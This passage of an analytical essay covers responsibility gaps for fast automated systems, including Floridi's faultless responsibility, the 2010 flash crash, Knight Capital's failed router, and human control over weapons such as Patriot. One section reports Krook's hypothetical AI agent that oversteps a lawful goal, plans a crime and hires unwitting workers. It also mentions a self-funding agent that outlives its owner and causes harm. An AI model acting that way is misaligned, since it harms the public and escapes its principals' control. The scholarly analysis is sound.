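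4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat these steps until the outcome is acceptable.

In the hospital case, the harmful outcome is the jam. Investigators begin with five companies that operate in the city, A to E. E shows from its records that it sent no cars down the street, so they rule it out. Each of the other four is responsible for the whole harm, not a quarter of it. A company can avoid responsibility only by showing that it took no part, even if it was careful or meant well.

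The companies then each cut their traffic by 10%, which brings the total to 1,080 cars an hour. This is still too many, so they cut it by another 10%, to 972, and the street clears.

Ideally, the companies would do this before anyone died. Floridi wanted the rule to be common knowledge, meaning that all the agents know it, know that the others know it, and so on. If A knows that it will be fully responsible for any jam, it has a reason to ask the others how many cars they are sending, and they have a reason to answer.

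The comparison with neural networks is imperfect. In a real network, the change to each weight depends on how much that weight affected the error. But by default, Floridi holds an agent that contributed a little as responsible as one that contributed a lot. He allowed people to adjust responsibility afterwards according to how easily each agent could have avoided the outcome, which makes the two procedures more similar.

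He took two examples from Dutch law. Cyclists may ride at most two abreast, and in 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held each of three cyclists riding side by side fully responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat moored alongside three others on a river where only three could moor abreast. The court held only the fourth responsible, because it would have been much harder for the others to move.

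Both decisions depended on who could easily have changed the situation, which is close to the control condition. A cyclist who sees a third rider arrive and stays alongside also knows what is happening, so she is at fault in the ordinary way, even if she was there first. The examples support holding several people responsible for the same thing, but they do not show that people can be responsible without fault.

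Another difficulty is deciding who belongs to the network. The drivers on the street that afternoon also helped to cause the jam, and none of them can show that they took no part, so by default each is fully responsible for the patient's death. Floridi would not want to accept that conclusion, and he said that applying the procedure requires understanding and insight. But the only obvious way to excuse the drivers is that they could not have known or done much about it, which brings back knowledge and control, the ordinary conditions for responsibility, as grounds for an exception.

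### Liability without blame

Even if A took every reasonable precaution, a court might order it to pay the patient's family under strict liability, which Floridi illustrated with the operators of nuclear power plants. The payment would give other companies a reason to be careful, but it would not show that A deserves resentment or punishment. A critic can therefore accept Floridi's procedure as a good rule for liability but deny that it identifies who is to blame.

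Floridi's account is not entirely clear about blame. He wrote that the agents who cause an outcome are morally answerable for it, meaning they are open to blame or praise. Later in the paper he wrote that the purpose lies in preventing evil and fostering good, "not in blaming or punishing agents". Perhaps he meant that blame is fitting but not the aim. But if an agent could not have done better, it is hard to see what anyone would be blaming it for.

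He gave two answers to the complaint of unfairness. One was that responsibility is sometimes tragic and really is unfair. He cited the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who held that people are responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when those outcomes are due to bad luck. This view has some merit, because a driver who hits a child through no fault of her own has reasons to visit the family that a passer-by does not have. But most of us would try to persuade her that she was not to blame.

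His other answer was that agents know the rule in advance. This makes the rule fairer for agents who can prevent the harm, but if they do nothing, they are at fault and their responsibility is no longer faultless. Agents who cannot prevent the harm are only warned that they may be held liable.

The ability to act also varies between people. Floridi noted that a successful executive can challenge an immoral policy or resign, while a young employee may not be able to. He also worried that the rule could make people overcautious. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, and a reckless third rider could then rely on prudent ones to get out of the way. He suggested incentives and something like insurance to encourage reasonable risks.

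In 2018 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi applied the model to AI, with designers, regulators and users sharing the responsibility. On their account, people can be responsible for outcomes they neither intended nor could control. This denies the first premise of the argument about fast machines. If they are right, the designers and the insurer are responsible even though nobody could have stopped the insurer's program in time. Because they know this, they have a reason to take care long before the program runs.

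This is the proposal's main advantage when machines decide quickly, since it does not depend on anyone intervening while the machine acts. Its procedure for correcting mistakes is less suited to fast decisions. A neural network can be corrected thousands of times during training without hurting anyone, but if investigators need 90 days to trace a fault in the insurer's program, the program will have refused another 108,000 claims before the first correction.

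### Whether there is a gap

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. Some harms are blameless, so nobody escapes blame they deserve. For other harms, designers, manufacturers, regulators or others are indirectly to blame. They thought the real danger was a control gap, which exists when a machine has too little control over what it does to keep the risk morally acceptable.

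This fits most of the cases well. A false alarm from the cancer program is bad luck if its makers chose the right balance between false alarms and missed cancers. If they chose badly, they are to blame for that choice. The bombing in Sparrow's example is harder to accept as bad luck because it looks so much like murder. But if the aircraft is not a moral agent, its attack on the prisoners is more like a brake failure than a crime, though the people who built and used it may still have been reckless.

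The case for a responsibility gap is stronger when many people each make a small mistake and the result is a disaster. Each may deserve a little blame, but the total may seem far too small, as it did after the ferry disaster that List discussed. Whether this is a gap depends on whether blame should match the harm or only the fault.

Experience with a technology can also remove the excuse of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It spread much faster than he expected. People could reasonably question at the time whether he had been negligent, because hardly anyone had experience with such programs. Someone who released a worm now would not have that excuse. Similarly, a company that releases a learning system today can hardly claim that it did not expect unpredictable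 behavior.

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who worry about responsibility gaps need to explain more clearly when they occur and why they would be bad. People accept that nobody is to blame for a lightning strike. A harmful program is different because someone usually chose to use it and often profited from it. This is a good reason to make that person pay for the harm and explain it, but it may not be a reason to want somebody to blame.

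Daniel Tigard had claimed a year earlier that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. He is surely right that people can learn to make new demands of companies and to correct machines in new ways. But the practice can adapt by changing what counts as responsibility, and people who think blame must be deserved will ask whether it is still deserved after such a change.

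Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) thought the debate had treated several problems as one. They distinguished four responsibility gaps, and Paul may face all of them.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might affect Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | No official or engineer was clearly at fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to others | The officials cannot tell him why he scored 34% |
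| Public accountability | Public bodies that can justify their decisions to citizens | The state cannot defend the program's standards in court |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | Nobody thinks it is their job to look for cases like his |

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability. Even if Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right that there is no culpability gap, Paul still has no explanation and nobody is looking for the next prisoner in his position. Strict liability would not solve these problems either, since the state could compensate him and carry on as before.

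### Taking responsibility and taking the blame

If nobody is responsible for a decision, perhaps someone could choose to take responsibility for it. An earlier proposal for autonomous weapons would have let a person of high standing accept blame in advance for whatever the weapons did. Maximilian Kiener rejected this in 2022 but defended a more modest idea. He argued that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, even after it has happened, in much the same way that they can give permission simply by consenting. For example, the head of the parole service could tell Paul that she will answer for the refusal. She would then owe him reasons and a response to his objections.

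She can make herself answerable for the program's score without becoming guilty. This is more plausible than the idea that she can become blameworthy by volunteering, since an innocent person who confesses to a crime does not become guilty of it. But if she cannot find out how the program reached its score, she cannot give the answers she has promised.

Not everybody will be satisfied with an explanation. John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who suffer harm want to find someone who deserves punishment, and that robots will cause more and more harm without being suitable targets for it. He called this a retribution gap. One danger he saw is that people will punish the wrong person. Someone who thinks the desire for retribution is a mistake might welcome the gap, but people will still have that desire when no one deserves punishment.

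The person wrongly blamed for an accident is often the one closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so a confused crew suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming only them overlooks the automation that had left them with little practice at manual flying.

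The insurer's doctor could easily end up in this position. Her name is on every refusal, although she had only 24 seconds for each one. Floridi's proposal seems to protect her, because it would hold the managers and developers responsible as well. He complained that people tend to blame a few leaders because they lack a better way to allocate responsibility.

However, his way of excusing agents could work against the doctor. She signed the letters, so she cannot show that she took no part. A company that supplied some of the training data might show this easily, especially if it has good records and can afford good lawyers. To protect the doctor, a court would have to ask what she could have known and done in the time she had, and ask the same about the managers who gave her so little time.

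### A logic of gaps

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), the logicians Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov studied gaps that can arise even when every agent is a competent adult. They counted an agent as responsible for an outcome if it had an option that would have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever the others did. By this test, all four navigation companies are responsible for the jam, because the street could have carried the traffic from any three of them. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame".

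Suppose each company had sent 400 cars instead of 300. Any three would have sent 1,200, so no company could have prevented the jam alone. By the same test, none of them is responsible. All of them would escape responsibility by making the traffic worse, which is a good reason to doubt that the test identifies who is to blame. Under Floridi's default, every company is still responsible because each took part.

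*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a different remedy. In its example, two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. If both dump it at the same time, neither could have saved the fish, so nobody is responsible. But suppose factory A decides first and B knows A's decision. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and A cannot be responsible under the test, because B might have killed them anyway.

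However, A could have held back, and then somebody would have been responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for nobody being responsible. With more agents, there can be third, fourth and higher orders. They prove that if a fixed number of agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than the number of agents.

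Having agents act in order helps only if later agents have information about what earlier ones have done. Programs that act within the same fraction of a second may not have this information, and the people watching them certainly won't. Designers who make the programs take turns could therefore give the last one a chance to prevent the harm and leave its owner without an excuse.

Taking turns does not always prevent a gap in responsibility. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent, neither could have guaranteed his survival, whichever decided first. Checking for such gaps can also be very hard. Thirty agents with two options each can produce more than a billion combinations of choices, and Jiang and Naumov show that the general problem belongs to a class for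 which computer scientists do not expect to find an efficient method.

Their test depends on control, not on knowledge or fault. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit him from behind. He could have avoided the collision by driving on, while the lorry driver could not have stopped in time. Under the test, the uncle was responsible and the lorry driver was not, even though the uncle was only trying to obey the law.

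### Crimes that nobody intended

AI agents can now hire people through online platforms, which creates a problem for criminal law. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal. The agent goes beyond its instructions and plans a crime, then pays several people to carry out small parts of it. The user did not intend a crime, and the workers may not know they are helping with one. The agent has no guilty mind in law, and its developer could not have predicted what it would do.

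AI agents can already hire people. Krook describes a platform called RentAHuman, where one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Nobody who took that job would suspect wrongdoing, and someone hired to deliver a sealed parcel might not either.

Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and separate offences for people who deliberately bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would be liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Making users strictly liable for a crime is more troubling than making a company pay compensation, because a criminal conviction normally expresses blame. Limiting strict liability to commonly known risks helps, much as it did in Floridi's proposal. If everybody knows that agents sometimes hire people for criminal purposes, a worker who asks no questions about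 a suspicious parcel is at least careless. But a court could then convict the worker for carelessness, without needing strict liability.

An agent might also outlive its owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize the agent's money without deciding whether the agent is conscious or deserves blame. Victims would be compensated only if the money was still there when the court acted, and a program can transfer money much faster than a court can issue an order.

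## 2010 to 2013: trading programs faster than human reaction

Trading firms had to deal with programs that act faster than people can long before anyone built AI agents. Exchanges record the time of each trade to a fraction of a second, so investigators can compare what a program did with what a person could have done in the same time. Three sets of records from 2010 to 2013 test Wiener's argument from speed.

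### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins the sequence of events at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

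The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while selling as many contracts earlier that year had taken the company more than five hours.

The 9% rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon began passing the contracts to one another. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program's sales target for the next minute is 1,800. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 60,000, the target rises to 5,400, even though no new buyers want to keep any. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but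 bought only about 200 more than they sold.

Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the futures exchange, told the US Senate that at 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. This triggered an automatic safeguard that stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

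The pause did not cover individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which in effect gave people hours to undo what had happened in an instant.

Nobody watching the last half-second of the fall could have stopped it. *T* in the time condition was then about 0.5 seconds, and the driver in the earlier example needed 1.5. But the steepest part of the slide had begun more than four minutes earlier, so people had time to notice the falling price and press a button. They did not know why it was falling. Many firms' programs had paused automatically, leaving staff to decide whether to continue trading, and some who could not tell what was happening withdrew from the market. Withdrawing was prudent for each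 firm but left even fewer buyers. The regulators' staff took 147 days to publish their explanation of the fall.

Five seconds is also too short for a person to understand a crash, so if the pause worked, it probably did so by giving buyers and their programs time to place new orders. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, urged regulators to require similar pauses in all US share markets. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well but thought five seconds might not be enough after major news. The main evidence that it worked is that the recovery came straight afterwards, but a single case cannot rule out that the selling was nearly over anyway.

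It is even less clear who was to blame. The seller, Waddell & Reed, says in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs sales of that size easily. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three previous days. It also cites a survey in which over 80% of US retail advisers attributed the day's volatility mainly to computers and high-frequency trading. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* concludes more cautiously that it is hard to isolate any one firm's part when algorithms interact.

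This resembles the traffic jam outside the hospital, in which each company's contribution was harmless by itself. But someone at the fund company chose to ignore the price, and that person did not have to decide at machine speed. Whether the choice was blameworthy depends on whether a careful trader would have foreseen the danger, and few had seen anything like it before May 2010.

### Knight Capital

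Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure in detail. Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

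The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had activated Power Peg. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

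When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which sent orders without counting them. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. Spread over the 45 minutes, the loss averages roughly $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, though the final amount depended on what the unwanted positions turned out to be worth.

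Knight had a warning 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an order. Their monitoring screen gave no alarm, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to the router. If the unwanted positions grew at a constant rate to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

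The technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they also began sending orders without limit. Moor had feared that people would use an override this way, intervening on a wrong guess and making things worse.

Knight's staff noticed and acted quickly enough to meet those parts of the time condition, but they took too long to understand the problem, and the losses grew in the meantime. Slow reflexes don't explain the delay, because 45 minutes is 1,800 times as long as the driver needed to start braking.

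However, the staff could have stopped the fault without understanding it, by disconnecting the router first and investigating afterwards. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it after five minutes would have kept the loss to about $51 million. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. Without one, a technician would have had to decide alone whether to shut down a router that carried at least 1% of US share trading.

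No person controlled or knew about any individual trade among the 4 million, so premise 3 of the argument was true of each. But people had left the old code in place for nine years, failed to retest it and installed the new code without a second check, and none of those decisions was fast. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. Any blame is therefore derivative, and it falls on several people who each did something fairly ordinary. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first under a new rule on market access. Knight paid $12 million, and the order named no individual as a respondent.

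### Crashes shorter than a second

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for much smaller events. They searched stock price records from 2006 to 2011, accurate to a thousandth of a second, for cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by at least 0.8% (40 cents on a $50 share) within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such spikes and crashes, or roughly 12 to 15 per trading day.

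The paper then compared events of different lengths and found an abrupt change in behaviour among the shortest. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), put the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. People and programs both took part in the market at longer timescales, but the paper argued that only programs did at shorter ones. It explained the change with a model in which many programs share a few strategies, so large groups of them do the same thing at the same moment. The ten stocks most prone to these events belonged to major international banks, which the paper presented as a hint of a connection with the financial crisis. This is only a hint, since bank shares were unusually volatile in those years for other reasons.

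Several later studies cast doubt on whether the programs were reacting to one another. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the crashes to market rules instead. US shares trade on many exchanges, and the rules protect only the best price on each. Traders can send "sweep" orders to several exchanges at once, and an aggressive sweep order can use up the best offers and move on to much worse ones before other offers arrive. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of events.

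A single order can move a price this sharply if few others are waiting. Suppose buyers have offered to take 300 shares at $50.00 and the next offer is at $49.58. Selling 500 shares at whatever price is available lowers the price by 0.84%, without any program reacting to another. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found that such gaps probably explain many events, and that it does not matter whether a person or a program cancelled the missing offers. Among 100 heavily traded stocks, they counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines on one day of frantic trading.

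These criticisms weaken the theory of a separate machine world, but they don't change how long the events lasted. An event of 1.5 seconds ends just as the driver would start to brake, and one of 0.65 seconds ends well before that. The stakes are usually much lower than at Knight, because each event affects a single stock. Braun and colleagues found that 25% of prices had almost recovered after one further trade, though fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades.

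### Sandberg on the gap between computation and control

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) gave a general account of such cases. He expected computers to become many orders of magnitude faster while people continued to deliberate at the same speed. This opens what he called a cybernetic gap between the speed of computation and the speed of control. He also described an ethical gap between computation and the human world, where people work out what the machines should aim for.

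Control can change suddenly as a gap in speed opens or closes. Sandberg pointed out that an empire can't hold a province if rebels can fortify it before the army arrives from the capital. Empires therefore gave local governors the power to act. The equivalent in a market is an automatic safeguard, which is quick but can only handle what its designers anticipated.

He distinguished several ways of losing control. The controller may be unable to follow the system or work out what to do in time, which describes Knight well. Sometimes each part works properly but the whole behaves badly, which is closer to the crash of 2010. Parts of a system may also fail to coordinate, as when E-mini trading stopped for five seconds while shares continued to trade.

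Sandberg also explained why firms do not slow down, citing an estimate that an advantage of one millisecond could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier. A trader who stopped to check the date would have been too late. Once the price was moving, even someone who knew the tweet was about an old war could lose money by acting on that knowledge alone.

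Knight's case suggests that computer speed explains only part of the gap. With a router a tenth as fast, Knight might have lost $46 million instead of $460 million, but its staff would have been just as confused. Knight could have narrowed the gap more cheaply by improving the screen and giving someone authority to shut the router down.

### Limits set in advance

Regulators and exchanges responded mainly by adding rules that work without human monitoring. Sandberg called circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large price move, a speeded-up form of governance.

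| Remedy | What someone decides beforehand | Effect on the time condition |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | The price move that stops trading | Lengthens *T* by the length of the pause |
| Pre-trade limit | The largest order or position allowed | Blocks the order, so nobody has to react |
| Kill switch | Who may stop the system, and when | Shortens *a*, but not *n* or *u* |
| Deliberate delay | How long each order must wait | Lengthens *T*, usually by too little to help a person |
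| Named person | Who must answer for the controls | None directly, but someone has a reason to set the others well |

Within weeks of the 2010 crash, US exchanges began pausing any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Since 2013 they have used price bands, which for most large companies are set 5% above and below the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The SEC made the bands permanent in 2019. A separate rule pauses the whole US share market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and this happened four times in March 2020.

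Sandberg warned that circuit breakers can create a false sense of security, because they stop only the events someone described in advance. Most of the events Johnson and colleagues counted are far too small to reach a 5% price band. Breakers can also stop too much trading. On 24 August 2015 the bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, some in funds that were hard to price because trading in the shares they held had also stopped.

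When Knight failed, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to block orders that exceeded a preset amount of capital or looked like duplicates. Knight broke the rule because its limits did not stop any orders. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked only $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. UK regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in 2024.

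The European Union has required algorithmic trading firms to have kill switches since 2018. The CFTC proposed a similar requirement for the US in 2015 but withdrew it in 2020 and adopted more general principles. A kill switch would have been useful at Knight only if someone had been willing to use it before finding the fault.

IEX, a US exchange that the SEC approved in 2016, has the best-known deliberate delay. It holds each order for 350 millionths of a second, which protects slower programs from faster ones, but a human driver needs about 4,000 times as long to react. US rules also place duties on individuals. The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify the broker's controls every year, and since 2017 people who design trading algorithms for US brokers have had to register as securities traders.

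### Whether limits keep someone responsible

All these measures move human judgment from the individual trade to an earlier decision about which trades to allow. The person who makes that decision has time to think, and she has control because she could have chosen a lower limit. She does not know which bad order will get through, but she knows roughly how big it can be, which is enough on the broader view of the knowledge condition. This is a good reply to premise 3 wherever the limit covers the harm.

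The limits will still allow some harms. Suppose an investor sells 200 shares at the bottom of a half-second dip and gets 40 cents less for each than she would have a moment later. She has lost $80, and no one has broken a rule. She can still ask the regulators to justify the 5% bands, which they chose knowing that such losses would happen. They can argue that narrower bands would keep interrupting normal trading. If they are right, she was unlucky and nobody is at fault, but otherwise they can be criticised for a poor decision.

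Harms that many firms cause together are more difficult, because each firm may be within its own limits. Floridi's faultless responsibility would hold all of them responsible by default. But it seems fairer to start by holding exchanges and regulators responsible, because only they can see the whole market and set a limit for it, and they have known since 2010 what can happen without one. Limits also suit trading unusually well, since a program can measure a price or a position instantly and exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards.

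Moving the decision earlier helps only if someone then gives it proper attention. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls by listing them, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing that it stated Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar mistake. Nobody was rushing him, but his signature provided about as little oversight as the insurance doctor's on a batch of refusals.

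## 2012 to 2026: human control over weapons that act in seconds

Unlike the trades that exchanges can cancel after a market crash, a missile strike on an aircraft is irreversible. Armed forces have still let some weapons fire automatically for decades, mainly because certain attacks arrive too quickly for people to stop by hand.

Many warships carry a close-in gun as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, a radar finds and tracks possible threats, and the gun fires without anyone's approval. An officer switches this mode on and can switch it off, so she is on the loop.

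Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second appears on the radar 9 km away, and the gun must open fire when the missile is 1.5 km from the ship. If the officer had to approve the shot, she would have 25 seconds. If she needs 20 seconds to notice the missile, rule out a friendly aircraft, decide and press a button, she can approve it in time. If the missile were three times as fast, she would have only about 8 seconds. She would also be too slow if two of the slower missiles appeared five seconds apart. Checking them one at a time, she would finish the second 40 seconds after the first appeared, which is ten seconds too late.

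### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether it was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). That is three times as long as the officer in the example needs.

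The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the crew fired in self-defence. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the criteria for this classification were too loose. It also found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

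The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found similar problems. The radio equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Crews had also learned to trust the software, which was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days they faced only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

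Even if the software's accuracy stays the same, a crew should trust its alarms much less when there are few missiles among many friendly flights. Suppose the software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a heavy attack with 900 missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it raises about 904 alarms, and fewer than one in 200 is false. With nine missiles and the same number of flights, it raises about 13 alarms, and about four are false.

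Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes a later Army Research Laboratory review, requested by a general who was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". The criticism is somewhat unfair, because the crews' instructors had taught them to trust the automation. The think tank CNAS blamed a complex mix of human and machine failures, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to organisations and technical design as well as to users.

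The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The crew in the Tornado case already had a button, which suggests that a button is not enough. The board also wanted changes to the software, displays and training, which would do more to help a crew recognize a false alarm.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense (2012) issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The following year, Article 36, a British campaign group, took up the phrase "meaningful human control" and applied it to decisions about lethal force. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases such as an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

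The current version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording sets no minimum level of judgment. An officer can exercise judgment by deciding when to switch on a gun, even if she has little control over what it then hits. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 version. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, describes the 2023 directive as its first major update in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

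The directive's more specific rules require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get the operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

The directive does not require senior officials to review supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against very fast or massed attacks, as long as the weapons target equipment, not people. This exempts some of the weapons that leave their operators the least time to act. The exemption makes sense for a gun that fires at missiles close to a ship. But a system meant to hit equipment can still kill people if it classifies an aircraft as a missile, as the Patriot did.

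### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 many governments and scholars supported meaningful human control, but nobody had explained in detail what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starting from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza held that we control an action if it results from a process that responds to reasons and is our own. A man with agoraphobia, for example, may see a good reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour but be unable to, so his behaviour doesn't respond to his reasons.

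Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and proposed two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

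Tracking concerns what a system would do if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It tracked the wrong property, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The same test applies to the ship's gun. Suppose the gun fires at anything flying below 500 metres and approaching faster than 200 metres per second.

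| What approaches | What the officer has reason to want | What the gun does |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, just above the waves | Fire | Fires |
| Airliner at 250 m/s, 10 km up | Hold fire | Holds fire |
| Friendly fighter at 250 m/s, 200 metres up | Hold fire | Fires |
| Small boat full of explosives | Fire | Holds fire |

The gun responds wrongly to both the fighter and the boat. The navy could buy better software. It could also keep friendly aircraft away from the ship and post sailors to watch for boats. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend this kind of remedy for self-driving cars, which could have lanes without cyclists or pedestrians. The Defense Science Board likewise wanted safe corridors for aircraft returning from missions.

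Tracing requires the officer to know that the gun cannot distinguish a fighter from a missile, and to realise that people could rightly blame her if she switched it on with friendly fighters nearby. If she knows both and clears the area before switching it on, the gun can be under meaningful human control even though she approves none of its shots. Like someone who sets a trading limit, she decided beforehand where, when and at what it could fire.

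The Patriot crew were in nearly the opposite position. They controlled the individual shot, but the computer's classification did not track the difference between a missile and a friendly bomber, and the crew did not understand the computer's limits well enough to correct it. Someone higher up may have met the tracing condition, since exercises had already shown that the identification equipment was faulty.

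The same person must both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave its use to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do, nobody meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a real responsibility gap.

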